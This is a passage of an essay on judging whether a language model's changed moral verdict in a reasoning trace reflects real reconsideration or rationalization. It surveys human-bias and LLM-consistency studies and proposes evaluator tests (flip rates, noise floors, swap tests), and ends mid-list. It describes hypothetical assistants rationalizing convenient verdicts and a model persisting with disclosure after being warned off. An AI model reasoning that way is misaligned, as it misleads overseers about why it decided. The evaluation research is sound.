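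Defenders of the method say that it can absorb what psychologists discover about bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that professional philosophers' judgments about cases varied with the order and wording of the cases, and that expertise and reflection didn't reduce the effect. A philosopher who knows this can try to correct for it, but people can't do this for biases they don't know about. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, therefore also asks people to consider what others believe and to seek out experiences that might offset their upbringing. His example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of Black working-class women. Huck's time on the raft with Jim did something similar for him, without any philosophical argument.

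Another objection is that the method can lead to more than one equilibrium, as it did with the owner's three judgments. Different people can also reach different equilibria. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes a model in which every member of a community reached an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly hard for the community to settle on a small number of them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to go back to where two people diverged and ask who decided better at that point. If neither did, both views may be justified. Making that comparison requires a record of how each person reached their view.

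Rechnitzer and Schmidt also argue that Rawls's second step is unnecessary. If people may use only judgments in which they have no stake, someone who suffers discrimination might have to leave out the judgment that it is unfair. If they may use only confident judgments, someone who hesitantly doubted that homosexuality was a sin, when nearly everyone said it was, would have had to ignore that doubt. Huck was upset, unsure and fond of Jim, so Rawls's conditions could have led him to set aside a judgment he should have kept and start from a mistaken principle.

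Rechnitzer and Schmidt would admit every judgment at the start and consider self-interest later, when deciding what to revise. They grant that selecting judgments first might save time when time is short. I find their case against exclusion convincing, but their alternative leaves room for rationalization, because the person whose judgment may be distorted also decides how much to discount it, and the same interest can distort that decision. A compromise is to keep the judgment but mark it as one that benefits the person who made it, so that somebody else can check it.

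### Reaching coherence by dropping the wrong judgment

A person can follow the whole procedure and still rationalize. Suppose the owner wants to keep the $400 and thinks of a third theory, that the firm must tell customers only about overcharges they ask about. This theory has one principle, implies the second and third judgments, and contradicts the first, so the owner adopts it and reverses the first. With Beisbart and colleagues' weights, the new position scores 0.989, the same as the strict theory with the five-cent judgment reversed. The formula accounts for the owner giving up one judgment in each case, but it has no term for which judgment it was or why the owner gave it up.

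The computer model breaks ties between options at random, but an owner who wants the money will choose the option that lets them keep it. The owner could also insist on simple principles only when simplicity saves money, much as the prejudiced participants in the college admissions study changed which achievements mattered. In either case the final position would be coherent, and even sincere if the owner had come to believe it.

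Coherence at the end is therefore poor evidence that someone reconsidered honestly. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* raises a related question about the fourth step of its recipe, how to choose between revising the principle and revising the judgment. One could choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most reasonable, or make the change that really is most reasonable. A rationalizer can easily satisfy the second option, because the convenient change will seem reasonable to them. The third gives the right answer but is no help to someone who doesn't already know it. Some further requirements on the path would help:

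- **Revision has to be open in both directions.** When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person must be able to give up either. If the owner's principles always survive when they save money and always yield when they cost money, the owner isn't really weighing them against the judgments.
- **There has to be a reason for dropping this judgment and not another.** The reason should cast doubt on the judgment itself, for example by showing that it rested on a factual mistake or overlooked somebody's interests. The cost of acting on the judgment might affect what the firm should do, but it doesn't show that the customer has no claim to the $400.
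- **The reason has to apply to similar cases.** If customers lose their claim to money by failing to check an invoice, a firm that undercharges someone by failing to check its own invoice should lose its claim too.
- **The new principle needs independent support.** It should have something in its favour besides the judgments it was chosen to fit and the convenience of the result.

The third theory does badly on these requirements. The departing customer's silence gives no reason to doubt that they would want the money back. But a customer might well prefer not to get a letter about five cents, which is a reason to keep the third judgment too. Someone who thought this through would probably keep all three judgments and look for a better principle.

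These requirements make rationalization harder but don't rule it out. A clever person can invent a reason that sounds independent, and may believe it. But each requirement lets an outsider check something they couldn't learn from the final position alone.

### Using the method to train language models

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that AI developers already do something like reflective equilibrium and should do it properly. In his comparison, the text a model first learns from is like a person's unfiltered moral judgments, and people's ratings of the model's answers are like considered judgments. One of his main examples is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to critique and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, or constitution. Brophy objects that this method revises the answers to fit the principles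 but doesn't revise the principles in response to a bad result in a particular case.

Brophy is right that this is a serious gap. A model trained this way on the principles of Huck's town would learn to turn Jim in. Brophy proposes scoring how well a model's judgments, its principles and the background theories fit together, and having people review the constitution when conflicts persist.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Brophy lists the constitution both among the principles and among the background theories that are supposed to test them. Developers would then be checking the constitution partly against itself, which Daniels's independence constraint is meant to prevent. Second, a score for coherence would improve whether the developers dropped a mistaken judgment or an inconvenient one, just as the owner's did. Human reviewers might notice the difference, but only if they asked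 why the developers dropped each judgment.

Brophy concedes that language models lack genuine understanding and that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting. His proposal is therefore mainly a method for companies to decide what to train models to do. It is much less useful for judging whether a model had good grounds for changing its verdict mid-trace.

His complaint about fixed principles also needs some updating. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic promises to work with Claude to discover things that would update the norms it trains Claude on, though it keeps some constraints fixed. This allows revision in both directions, at least in principle, but the revision happens over successive versions of the document, and Anthropic makes the decisions.

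### What are a model's initial commitments?

To apply the method to a model's own verdicts, we would need to know what commitments the model starts with. We can't infer these from its training text, because that contains almost every moral view people have written down. The first verdict in a trace is a more natural choice, but it could be an accident of one run. The principles a model states are not reliable either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their judgments of concrete cases, and justifications that changed depending on who the model thought the user was.

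The best candidates for a model's starting commitments are probably the verdicts and principles it gives consistently when evaluators repeat the question, reword it and vary who seems to be asking. If the printer firm's assistant gives the verdict "must tell" in 95 of 100 such runs, evaluators can reasonably treat that as a starting commitment, whether or not the model believes anything.

Consistency doesn't make a commitment credible, though. In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Catherine Elgin, whose work they build on, thinks coherence should rest on commitments with some independent claim to acceptance. A sycophantic model might consistently side with its users, but that wouldn't be evidence that they were right. Anthropic says it has a commercial incentive that might affect which traits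 it brings out in Claude.

Asking the model whether it accepts its principles doesn't solve the problem. The web guide *Claude's Constitution* describes an experiment in which Anthropic showed four Claude models the constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Claude Mythos Preview opened with "yes" every time, while Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48% of its responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. The guide notes a circularity problem, since training on a constitution could teach a model to approve of it even if the constitution were bad.

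### Attempts in 2026

Several recent systems carry out parts of the method. *Reflect* (2026) has a model write an answer, reason in plain language about whether it violates any of a given set of principles, and revise it. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to do this kind of reasoning themselves. On principles they hadn't trained on, these models won 82.5% to 94.7% of head-to-head comparisons against models that only had the principles in their instructions. This is strong evidence that models can learn to follow unfamiliar principles. But in both systems the principles are given, so a model that followed them perfectly would have no way to discover that one of them was wrong.

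*Beyond Preferences* (2026) works in the opposite direction, deriving principles from people's reasons and values. It then evaluates those principles for qualities such as clarity, coherence and fairness. A developer could combine the two approaches, using people's judgments to revise the principles and the principles to question some of the judgments. The developer would still need to record, for each conflict, whether they revised the principle or gave up the judgment, and why.

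Models could also help people apply the method. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests using them to compare principles, find counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments, but warns that fluent language doesn't prove moral reliability. This seems promising because people often fail to think of the rival theory that would have let them keep a judgment. The printer firm's owner could ask a model for ten principles that fit all three judgments before giving any of them up.

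*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to carrying out reflective equilibrium in full on a model. Its algorithm repeatedly picks a question, discards the model's current answer and draws a new one in light of the model's answers to all the other questions, so any answer can change to fit the rest. Qiu and colleagues connect this procedure with reflective equilibrium and explain mathematically why such methods can make models more accurate without anyone telling them the right answers.

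In their explanation, seeking coherence improves accuracy when what the model learned from its initial training text is already close to whatever produces the correct answers. Researchers can test this on factual questions, where the answers are known, but disputed moral questions have no agreed answers. A model that made its moral verdicts more coherent could therefore be correcting its mistakes or spreading them.

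## Did a morally relevant feature drive the change?

If the printer firm must tell one customer about a $400 overcharge, it must also tell another customer in the same position. We can judge the second case differently only if it differs from the first in a way that matters morally. An April credit for $400 is such a difference, but the customer's surname and the month of the mistake are not.

Judging like cases alike requires that a verdict stay the same when only irrelevant features change, and that it respond when relevant ones do. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses both conditions to define what it calls a coherent policy. The second is needed because a model that answered "need not tell" in every case would satisfy the first.

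The requirement needs one adjustment for a reasoning trace, because the case stays the same while the model reasons and only the features it has taken into account change. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the feature that comes up at the turning point is relevant and whether the verdict depends on it. To find out, the evaluator has to edit the case and run the model again.

### Separating an effect from noise

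The basic test uses two versions of a case that differ in one feature. The evaluator runs both versions many times, or runs many such pairs once each, and measures how often the verdict differs between versions, which is called the flip rate. A model's output is partly random, so some verdicts would change even if the evaluator repeated the same version. The rate of change on repetition is the noise floor, and only a flip rate above it is evidence that the feature mattered.

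The evaluator has to measure both shares in the same way. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a dilemma nine times out of ten and one other verdict the rest of the time. A single new run will differ from the usual verdict 10% of the time, but three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, because one odd answer is enough. An evaluator who compared single runs of an edited case against a 27% noise floor could miss a large effect.

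With many runs of each version, the evaluator can calculate the noise. If the model gives a verdict with probability p and the evaluator runs it n times, the share of runs with that verdict has a variance of p(1 − p)/n from chance alone. For p = 0.5 and n = 100, this is 0.0025, or a standard deviation of five percentage points. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* subtracts this amount from the variance between different wordings of the same case. If five wordings produced shares of 45%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 55%, their variance would be 0.00145. This is less than the 0.0025 expected from chance, so there would be no sign that the wording mattered.

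### Chip Ellsworth and Tyrone Payton

*The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) reports this kind of test on people. The researchers first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should affect whether it is permissible to harm that person for a greater good. Most ruled out the victim's birthday (92%), race (87%) and nationality (87%).

In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save a hundred people trapped in a bus. For half of the students, the man was Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III and they belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested the victim's race without stating it. The students rated both the act and general principles, such as the claim that it is sometimes necessary to let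 an innocent person die to save more people.

Politically liberal students supported the sacrifice and the principles behind it more strongly when the victim was Chip. Students who were more conservative showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared in a story about an overloaded lifeboat, in which only the victim's name varied. In a study of military attacks, conservatives' answers varied instead. They accepted unintended civilian deaths more readily when the dead were Iraqi than when they were American.

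The samples were small and the statistical support was moderate (p = 0.03 for the key result in both the trolley and lifeboat studies), but the comparison gave evidence of an influence that the participants' own accounts missed. When Uhlmann and colleagues asked some of the lifeboat participants whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, 92% said no. A participant who defended the sacrifice by appealing to the greater good would have seemed to be applying a principle they already held, but the victim's name had probably influenced how strongly they endorsed that principle.

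Another 38 students read both trolley stories, one after the other. Liberals' answers again depended on which name they saw first, but nearly everyone then gave almost the same answers to the second story, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets. Seeing both versions made people consistent without removing the influence of the first name. Evaluators should therefore give a model each version in a separate conversation. If the printer firm's assistant handled two overcharges in one conversation, it might treat them alike only because the conversation still contained its first answer.

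### Eleven edits to everyday quarrels

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model wrote eleven edited versions of each post, and four others, all current in early 2025, gave about 129,000 verdicts on the edited posts. These four models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

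| Kind of edit | What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A trivial detail, such as the time of day | 6.9% |
| Surface | One sentence removed | 7.9% |
| Surface | One irrelevant sentence added | 8.1% |
| Persuasion | Narrator reports that others support them | 9.1% |
| Persuasion | Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Persuasion | Narrator says the other party often acts this way | 10.6% |
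| Persuasion | Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% |
| Persuasion | Narrator reports that others blame them | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | Narrator admits to having acted this way before | 12.1% |
| Viewpoint | First person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| Viewpoint | Third person | 27.3% |

On average, models changed 7.5% of their verdicts after surface edits, 10.8% after persuasion edits and 24.3% after viewpoint edits. The noise floor averaged 8.3%, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had little effect beyond noise. This slightly understates the effect. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, but they ran each edited post only once. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a single repeat would differ from its most common verdict only about a third to two-thirds as often, so the comparable noise floor is roughly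 3% to 6%. GPT-4.1's three runs disagreed on only 3.9% of posts, but it changed 7.3% of its verdicts after surface edits.

Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because a deleted sentence can matter. For example, one deleted sentence gave the narrator's age, height and weight in a post about body image.

The viewpoint result is far larger than noise could plausibly explain, but it is harder to interpret. The models judged the original posts with the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", and the rewritten ones with labels such as "At fault". A person can be at fault without being an asshole, so the models were answering a slightly different question. Merely moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts on unedited posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that rewriting a story can subtly change how responsible or deliberate people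 seem. To isolate the effect of viewpoint, an evaluator would need to use the same question and labels for every version.

### When an extra sentence is evidence

The persuasion edits changed about three percentage points more verdicts than the surface edits did. Not all of these changes should count as failures. In one post, a woman describes rejecting her husband's choice of gift, and the edited version adds, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". The added line suggests a habit rather than just a bad day. It also means she has had earlier chances to notice and correct the habit, which bears on how much she is to blame.

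Suppose the reader thought a bad day and a habit were equally likely explanations, and that someone with the habit is three times as likely to write that sentence as someone having a bad day. Then the reader should raise the probability of a habit from 50% to 75%. If the reader was already close to blaming her, changing the verdict is a proper response to the new evidence.

The opinions of the narrator's friends are weaker evidence, because the friends have probably heard only one side. The narrator's own claim of innocence is weaker still. In another post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking Earl Grey because caffeine makes her severely anxious. The edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him, although he had treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions. His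 certainty might reveal something about his character, but it has little bearing on whether he should have questioned her choice of tea. A feature's relevance therefore depends partly on what the verdict is about.

Emotions raise the same difficulty. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added phrases like "Feeling joy" to short descriptions of acts, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. Positive emotions raised one small model's acceptability ratings by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were much less sensitive, and human raters showed no systematic shift. Joy has almost no bearing on whether buying the puppy is permissible. Remorse is less clear, since it may suggest that the person sees something morally bad about the act. Although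 remorse is a negative emotion, it tended to raise the models' ratings.

### What newer models notice and what they decide

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in three simulated jobs. In one, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down over cost. The researchers wrote five wordings of each case, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict changed with the cost to the customer, as it should, because that cost is morally relevant. It recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the extra cost was insignificant, and in 2% when it would take half of the customer's monthly pension.

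Yet wording alone could also make a large difference. In one of the three jobs, at one level of stakes, how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the measured action varied by 99 percentage points between wordings. Eight of the nine models varied by more than 50 points in at least one case. These are worst cases, and they came from rewording the whole scenario, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits changed a sentence or less. In a separate test on an insider-trading scenario, wording and sentence structure had a strong effect, while the name of the stock had only a weak one.

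Models seem to be more consistent at noticing morally relevant features. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material, and scored how similar the lists were in meaning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases.

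Some of the distracting material came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which had looked at models' choices instead. Unpleasant but irrelevant anecdotes, such as one about a foul smell, made one small model about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the right action in clear-cut dilemmas. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models, but they are compatible. A model can identify the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently, so a sensible list of considerations in a trace doesn't show that they determined its verdict.

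A model's decision can also depend on how openly a feature is presented. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday dilemmas about a person whose race and gender were either stated or deducible from a logic puzzle. When the models had to deduce them, they turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often, while decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the analysis included only correctly solved puzzles, although three models moved the other way.

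Shafiei and colleagues think that models have learned to be careful when a prompt resembles a fairness test. The puzzle also gives the model extra work, but they argue that a general disturbance would have affected both kinds of decision equally. That isn't certain, since a distraction could push decisions mainly in one direction. Still, the result is a good reason to test with the feature implied, as Uhlmann and colleagues did with names, as well as stated, because a model that passes when the feature is labeled might fail when it isn't.

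### Who decides what is relevant?

One objection is that moral theories disagree about which features matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. The models became more willing to break a moral rule when the hostages were "your family", when the text spelled out the benefits, or when it described the suffering vividly. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points.

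A strict utilitarian would say that whose family the hostages are makes no moral difference, but many people think we owe more to our relatives than to strangers. Theories also disagree about whether killing civilians on purpose is worse than killing the same number as a foreseen side effect. Even the relevance of group membership is open to dispute. Uhlmann and colleagues considered whether some participants might see past injustice as a reason to protect a Black victim. The 132 people whom Sauter and Schirmer surveyed responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to stated benefits, but a human survey can't settle which features are morally relevant.

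Particularists raise a deeper objection. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature can count in favour of an act in one context and against it in another. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a bully's pleasure in humiliating a classmate makes the act worse. If Dancy is right, nobody can write a list of relevant features that works for every case.

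But the test doesn't need such a list. It compares two versions of one case and keeps the context fixed. A particularist who thinks the firm must tell Smith but not Jones still has to point to some difference between their situations. If only the surnames differ, the particularist has to explain why surnames matter here. The 38 students who read about both Chip and Tyrone could have defended different answers for the two. They hardly ever gave different answers, and all 38 wrote that race should not be a factor.

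Particularism gives evaluators a reason not to generalize from a few cases, and the experiments support that caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for coherence when dealing with a chemical spill, but 0.21 when answering a customer's question about data policy.

Many people also agree that some features are morally irrelevant. In Uhlmann and colleagues' survey, 80% of students ruled out the victim's gender, but only 51% ruled out health, 46% ruled out how close the victim was to them, and 38% ruled out age. An evaluator can therefore test for distortion using features like race and gender, and report the effects of age or family ties without calling them errors. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) varied the pronouns and gender markers in short moral statements and found that models from six families consistently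 favoured non-binary subjects and disfavoured men.

People can agree about which features are morally relevant and still be wrong. Most adults in Huck Finn's town would have said that Jim's race was relevant to whether Huck should turn him in. The safest features to vary are those that have no weight in any serious moral theory, such as a customer's surname or the weather on the day of a quarrel.

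### Relevant features that do no work

Passing tests of irrelevant features isn't enough to show that a model is responding to the relevant ones. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model producing the same generic answer every time would look perfectly stable. A model that holds firmly to one choice can look stable in the same way. In the data-policy case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to disclose the details at every level of stakes. It sometimes insisted on disclosing them even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

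A feature cited in a trace can also be morally relevant without having influenced the verdict. Someone who approved of sacrificing Chip could have cited the hundred lives saved, which do matter. But the students who read about Tyrone also had a hundred lives to consider, and a feature that is the same in both versions can't by itself explain why the answers differ.

Suppose the departing customer has asked the printer firm not to contact her again. The assistant first concludes that the firm must tell her about the $400, then remembers her request and decides that the firm doesn't have to. Her request is relevant, though it may not be decisive. But if the assistant decides to write to her when an insurer would pay the refund, even though the request is still in her file, the request can't explain why the two decisions differ.

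The evaluator can also delete the request but keep the firm paying. If the assistant still changes its verdict to "need not tell", the request probably had little influence on the change. This doesn't follow when there is more than one good reason for the new verdict. If the April credit were also on her account, "need not tell" could be justified without the request, and the evaluator would have to remove both.

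## Is examining unwelcome arguments harder a sign of rationalization?

Suppose the printer firm's assistant considers two arguments before it changes its verdict. It raises four objections to the argument that the firm must tell the customer because the $400 is hers, but takes only half a sentence to accept that the firm can stay silent because a message might confuse her. This uneven scrutiny would look suspicious even if every line of the trace were true.

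Asymmetric scrutiny means examining arguments against a favoured view more closely than arguments for it. Psychologists have found it in people many times, but it isn't obviously a fault. People also check surprising claims more closely than expected ones, and they are usually right to do so.

### Experiments on people

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment in 1979. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, by Guess and Coppock, describes the design and reports an exact replication. Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers varied which research method supported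 which conclusion. The students saw the results first, then the methods, some criticisms and the replies to them.

Supporters of the death penalty thought the study that found deterrence was better done and more convincing. Opponents preferred the other one. Both groups also reported that reading the two studies had moved them further towards their own side. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern among 118 people online in 2014:

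| Average on scales from −8 to 8 | 1979: supporters | 1979: opponents | 2014: supporters | 2014: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much better done the pro-deterrence study seemed | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| How much more convincing it seemed | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the usual conclusion that mixed evidence drives people further apart. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they received. Earlier replications that measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed, also found no polarization. People seem to judge unwelcome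 evidence harshly and still be able to learn from it. Similarly, if a model raises four objections to an argument in its trace, the argument may still have affected its verdict.

Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), studied how people judge unwelcome arguments. In their first experiment, 54 students rated 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues. Most were moral issues, such as whether it is ever appropriate to strike a child and whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt. Each argument had one premise and a conclusion, for example that executions risk killing innocent people, so the state should abolish the death penalty. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they agreed with it.

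On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent longer reading them. They then had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about one conclusion on each issue. They generally wrote more arguments about conclusions they disagreed with, and most of those arguments were refutations. In a second experiment, the averages were 5.21 arguments about an unwelcome conclusion and 3.45 about a welcome one. Some of the extra arguments repeated the same objection in different words, especially when the person felt strongly about the issue.

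*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two studies, with 126 and 136 students, that used arguments from real interest groups about gun control and affirmative action. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked the students to set their feelings aside, but the students still tended to rate arguments on their own side as stronger. Those who knew most about politics, and those with the strongest views, spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing arguments. When students could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable third took 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with.

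Knowing more evidently helped these students think of more objections but didn't make them fairer. Taber and Lodge also measured attitude change directly and found that the knowledgeable students' attitudes became more extreme. But everyone in their rating task read the same balanced set of arguments, so there was no comparison group here either.

### Checking hard without being dogmatic

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defends some of this behaviour by distinguishing it from dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that her view is true, that any evidence against it must therefore be misleading, and that she can ignore misleading evidence. One problem with this reasoning is that it makes her beliefs depend on luck. If two equally reliable experts disagree, she will side with whichever one she consulted first and dismiss the other.

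Kelly contrasts two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's dialogues who hears Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. In both versions, Cebes is already convinced that it isn't. The first Cebes concludes that the argument must contain a mistake but doesn't look for it. The second also suspects a mistake, so he goes through the argument with unusual care and finds that a word changes meaning halfway through. He wouldn't have found the mistake without his prior belief, but he rejects the argument because of the mistake, which anyone can check.

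Even a wish can lead someone to look for a flaw in an argument, as in basis shifting. Kelly mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find something wrong with the arguments that people lack knowledge and free will. If that wish led him to a real flaw, the flaw counts as much as it would if someone who wanted the arguments to succeed had found it.

Scientists similarly spend much more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results the theory already explains, and Kelly doubts that this is unreasonable. Edwards and Smith add that looking for a fallacy takes effort, so it makes sense to look where one is likely. But they say the person's original belief must have been reasonable, which they doubt is always true for issues like abortion, and that repeating an objection doesn't make it count twice.

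### A worked example

Suppose Ana is 90% sure of some claim, P. She also thinks that arguments for true conclusions are flawed 30% of the time and arguments for false conclusions 90% of the time. She meets one argument for P and one against it. Their chances of being flawed are:

- Argument for P: (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.36
- Argument against P: (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.84

If Ana has time to check only one argument properly and wants to find a flaw, she should check the one against P, whether or not she wants P to be true.

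Suppose a proper check finds any flaw there is. A flaw in the argument against P is three times as likely if P is true (0.9) as if P is false (0.3), so finding one raises her odds on P from 9:1 to 27:1, or from 90% to 96.4%. If she finds no flaw, her confidence should fall to about 56%. She has an 84% chance of finding a flaw and a 16% chance of finding none, so looking harder at the unwelcome argument leaves her confidence at 90% on average.

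Ana can become overconfident by giving too much weight to the argument she hardly looked at. Suppose she finds the flaw, remembers that she noticed nothing wrong with the argument for P, and forgets that she only glanced at it. She then treats it as having passed a proper check. Passing would be seven times as likely if P is true (0.7) as if P is false (0.1), so her odds on P rise from 27 to 1 (96.4%) to 189 to 1 (99.5%). If her glance would have caught only one flaw in ten, noticing nothing should have raised her confidence to just 96.6%, so her remaining doubt is about a seventh of what it should be.

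This mistake compounds. If Ana then glances at two more arguments for P and makes the same mistake with both, her odds reach 9,261 to 1, provided that flaws in the different arguments are independent. A model can make this mistake many times in a long reasoning trace.

### Does the imbalance need correcting?

Kelly accepts that people who know about this habit should be less confident in the beliefs it has probably favoured. He is more lenient towards people who don't know about it. If someone's only source on a man called Leopold passes on every bad report and suppresses the good ones, they can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they discover what the source is doing. This leniency is hard to extend to a reasoning trace, because the trace shows how briefly the model examined each argument, and the model can use it when reaching a verdict.

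Emily McWilliams replied that these beliefs can also violate Kelly's own standard of believing in proportion to one's evidence. McWilliams calls a consideration against a belief a "motivated defeater" if the person, differently motivated, would have found it by thinking further about what they already knew. Ana might have noticed the weakness in the argument for P if she had been hoping P was false. Philosophers disagree about whether something she never thought of is part of her evidence. In a later chapter, *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*, McWilliams argues that a belief can be justified by that standard even when the person gathered and processed the evidence in a biased way, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the standard is complete. That doubt seems right for moral verdicts, because the assistant's verdict might fit every consideration in its trace even if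 the assistant looked for considerations on only one side.

Myers proposes a different test in *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny*. Close examination is virtuous only if the unwelcome evidence has a real chance of lowering the person's confidence. Vicious scrutiny is a performance by someone whose mind is already made up, and Myers thinks it fails for the same reasons as dogmatism. Ana passes this test, since a sound argument against P would have lowered her confidence from 90% to 56%. An evaluator can apply it to a model by supplying an unwelcome argument with no flaw in it. If the model criticizes that argument as confidently as a bad one, its examination does little to distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

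In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) goes further than Kelly, arguing that even people who know they are checking selectively can be rational. He compares looking for a flaw in an argument to looking for a word that fits some letters and blanks. Someone who finds a word knows that there is one, but someone who doesn't can't tell whether no such word exists or they missed it, and should be unsure how much to conclude. Finding a flaw therefore moves a person's confidence a lot, and failing to find one moves it only a little the other way.

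In one of Dorst's examples, a person who is 25% confident that guns increase safety looks for a flaw in a study supporting that claim. Finding one lowers their confidence to 20%, while finding nothing leaves it near 25%, so the average afterwards is 24.2%. Each search can be expected to make the person more accurate, yet a long series can predictably move them towards one side of the debate. Ana's average stayed at 90% because her calculation follows standard probability theory, which rules out an expected shift. A forum reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, objects to giving up that rule.

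Dorst also concedes that someone choosing a policy for their whole life would expect to be more accurate if they checked both sides evenly. A developer who trains a model chooses how it will reason in millions of conversations, which is much closer to choosing a lifelong policy than to deciding which of two studies to read. Even if Dorst is right about a single decision, developers have good reason to train models to check both sides evenly.

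### When the wrong side gets the scrutiny

Examining unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones is, by itself, weak evidence of rationalization. It becomes much stronger evidence when the thinker decides how hard to check based on what they want to be true rather than what the evidence makes likely, or when they never account for the arguments they left unchecked.

The difference is easier to see when the verdict changes, because Kelly's defence protects the view a thinker already holds. Suppose the printer firm's assistant consistently starts from "must tell". Arguments for silence would then be surprising, so if the assistant followed its starting view, it would check those hardest. If it instead looks for flaws in the reasons for telling and readily accepts the reasons for silence, its starting view can't explain the pattern, but the firm's interest can. The assistant may also just be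 trying out objections to its own view, which is good practice, but then it should test the new view as well before adopting it.

### Measuring scrutiny in a trace

An evaluator can start by counting the objections the model raises to each argument. Edwards and Smith's results are a good reason to count only distinct objections, so that "she could have checked the invoice" and "the invoice was available to her" count once. Whoever counts them shouldn't know which verdict is convenient. The word count of the examination is the nearest equivalent of reading time. Some arguments take longer to discuss, so it helps to edit the arguments to similar length and complexity, as Taber and Lodge did.

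The standard of proof matters more than either count. In the second trace at the printer firm, the assistant accepted without evidence that a message "might only confuse" the customer. If it had also demanded proof that the missing $400 had caused her hardship before giving the debt any weight, it would have applied a stricter standard to one side than to the other.

All these measures have the same weakness, which is that the arguments on one side may really be worse. A swap test deals with this by making the same form of argument support opposite verdicts. The evaluator could give the assistant one of these two reports, each in a separate conversation:

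- The firm emailed 1,000 former customers and 60 replied. Of those, 48 said they would not want to hear about an old billing error. So the firm need not tell this customer.
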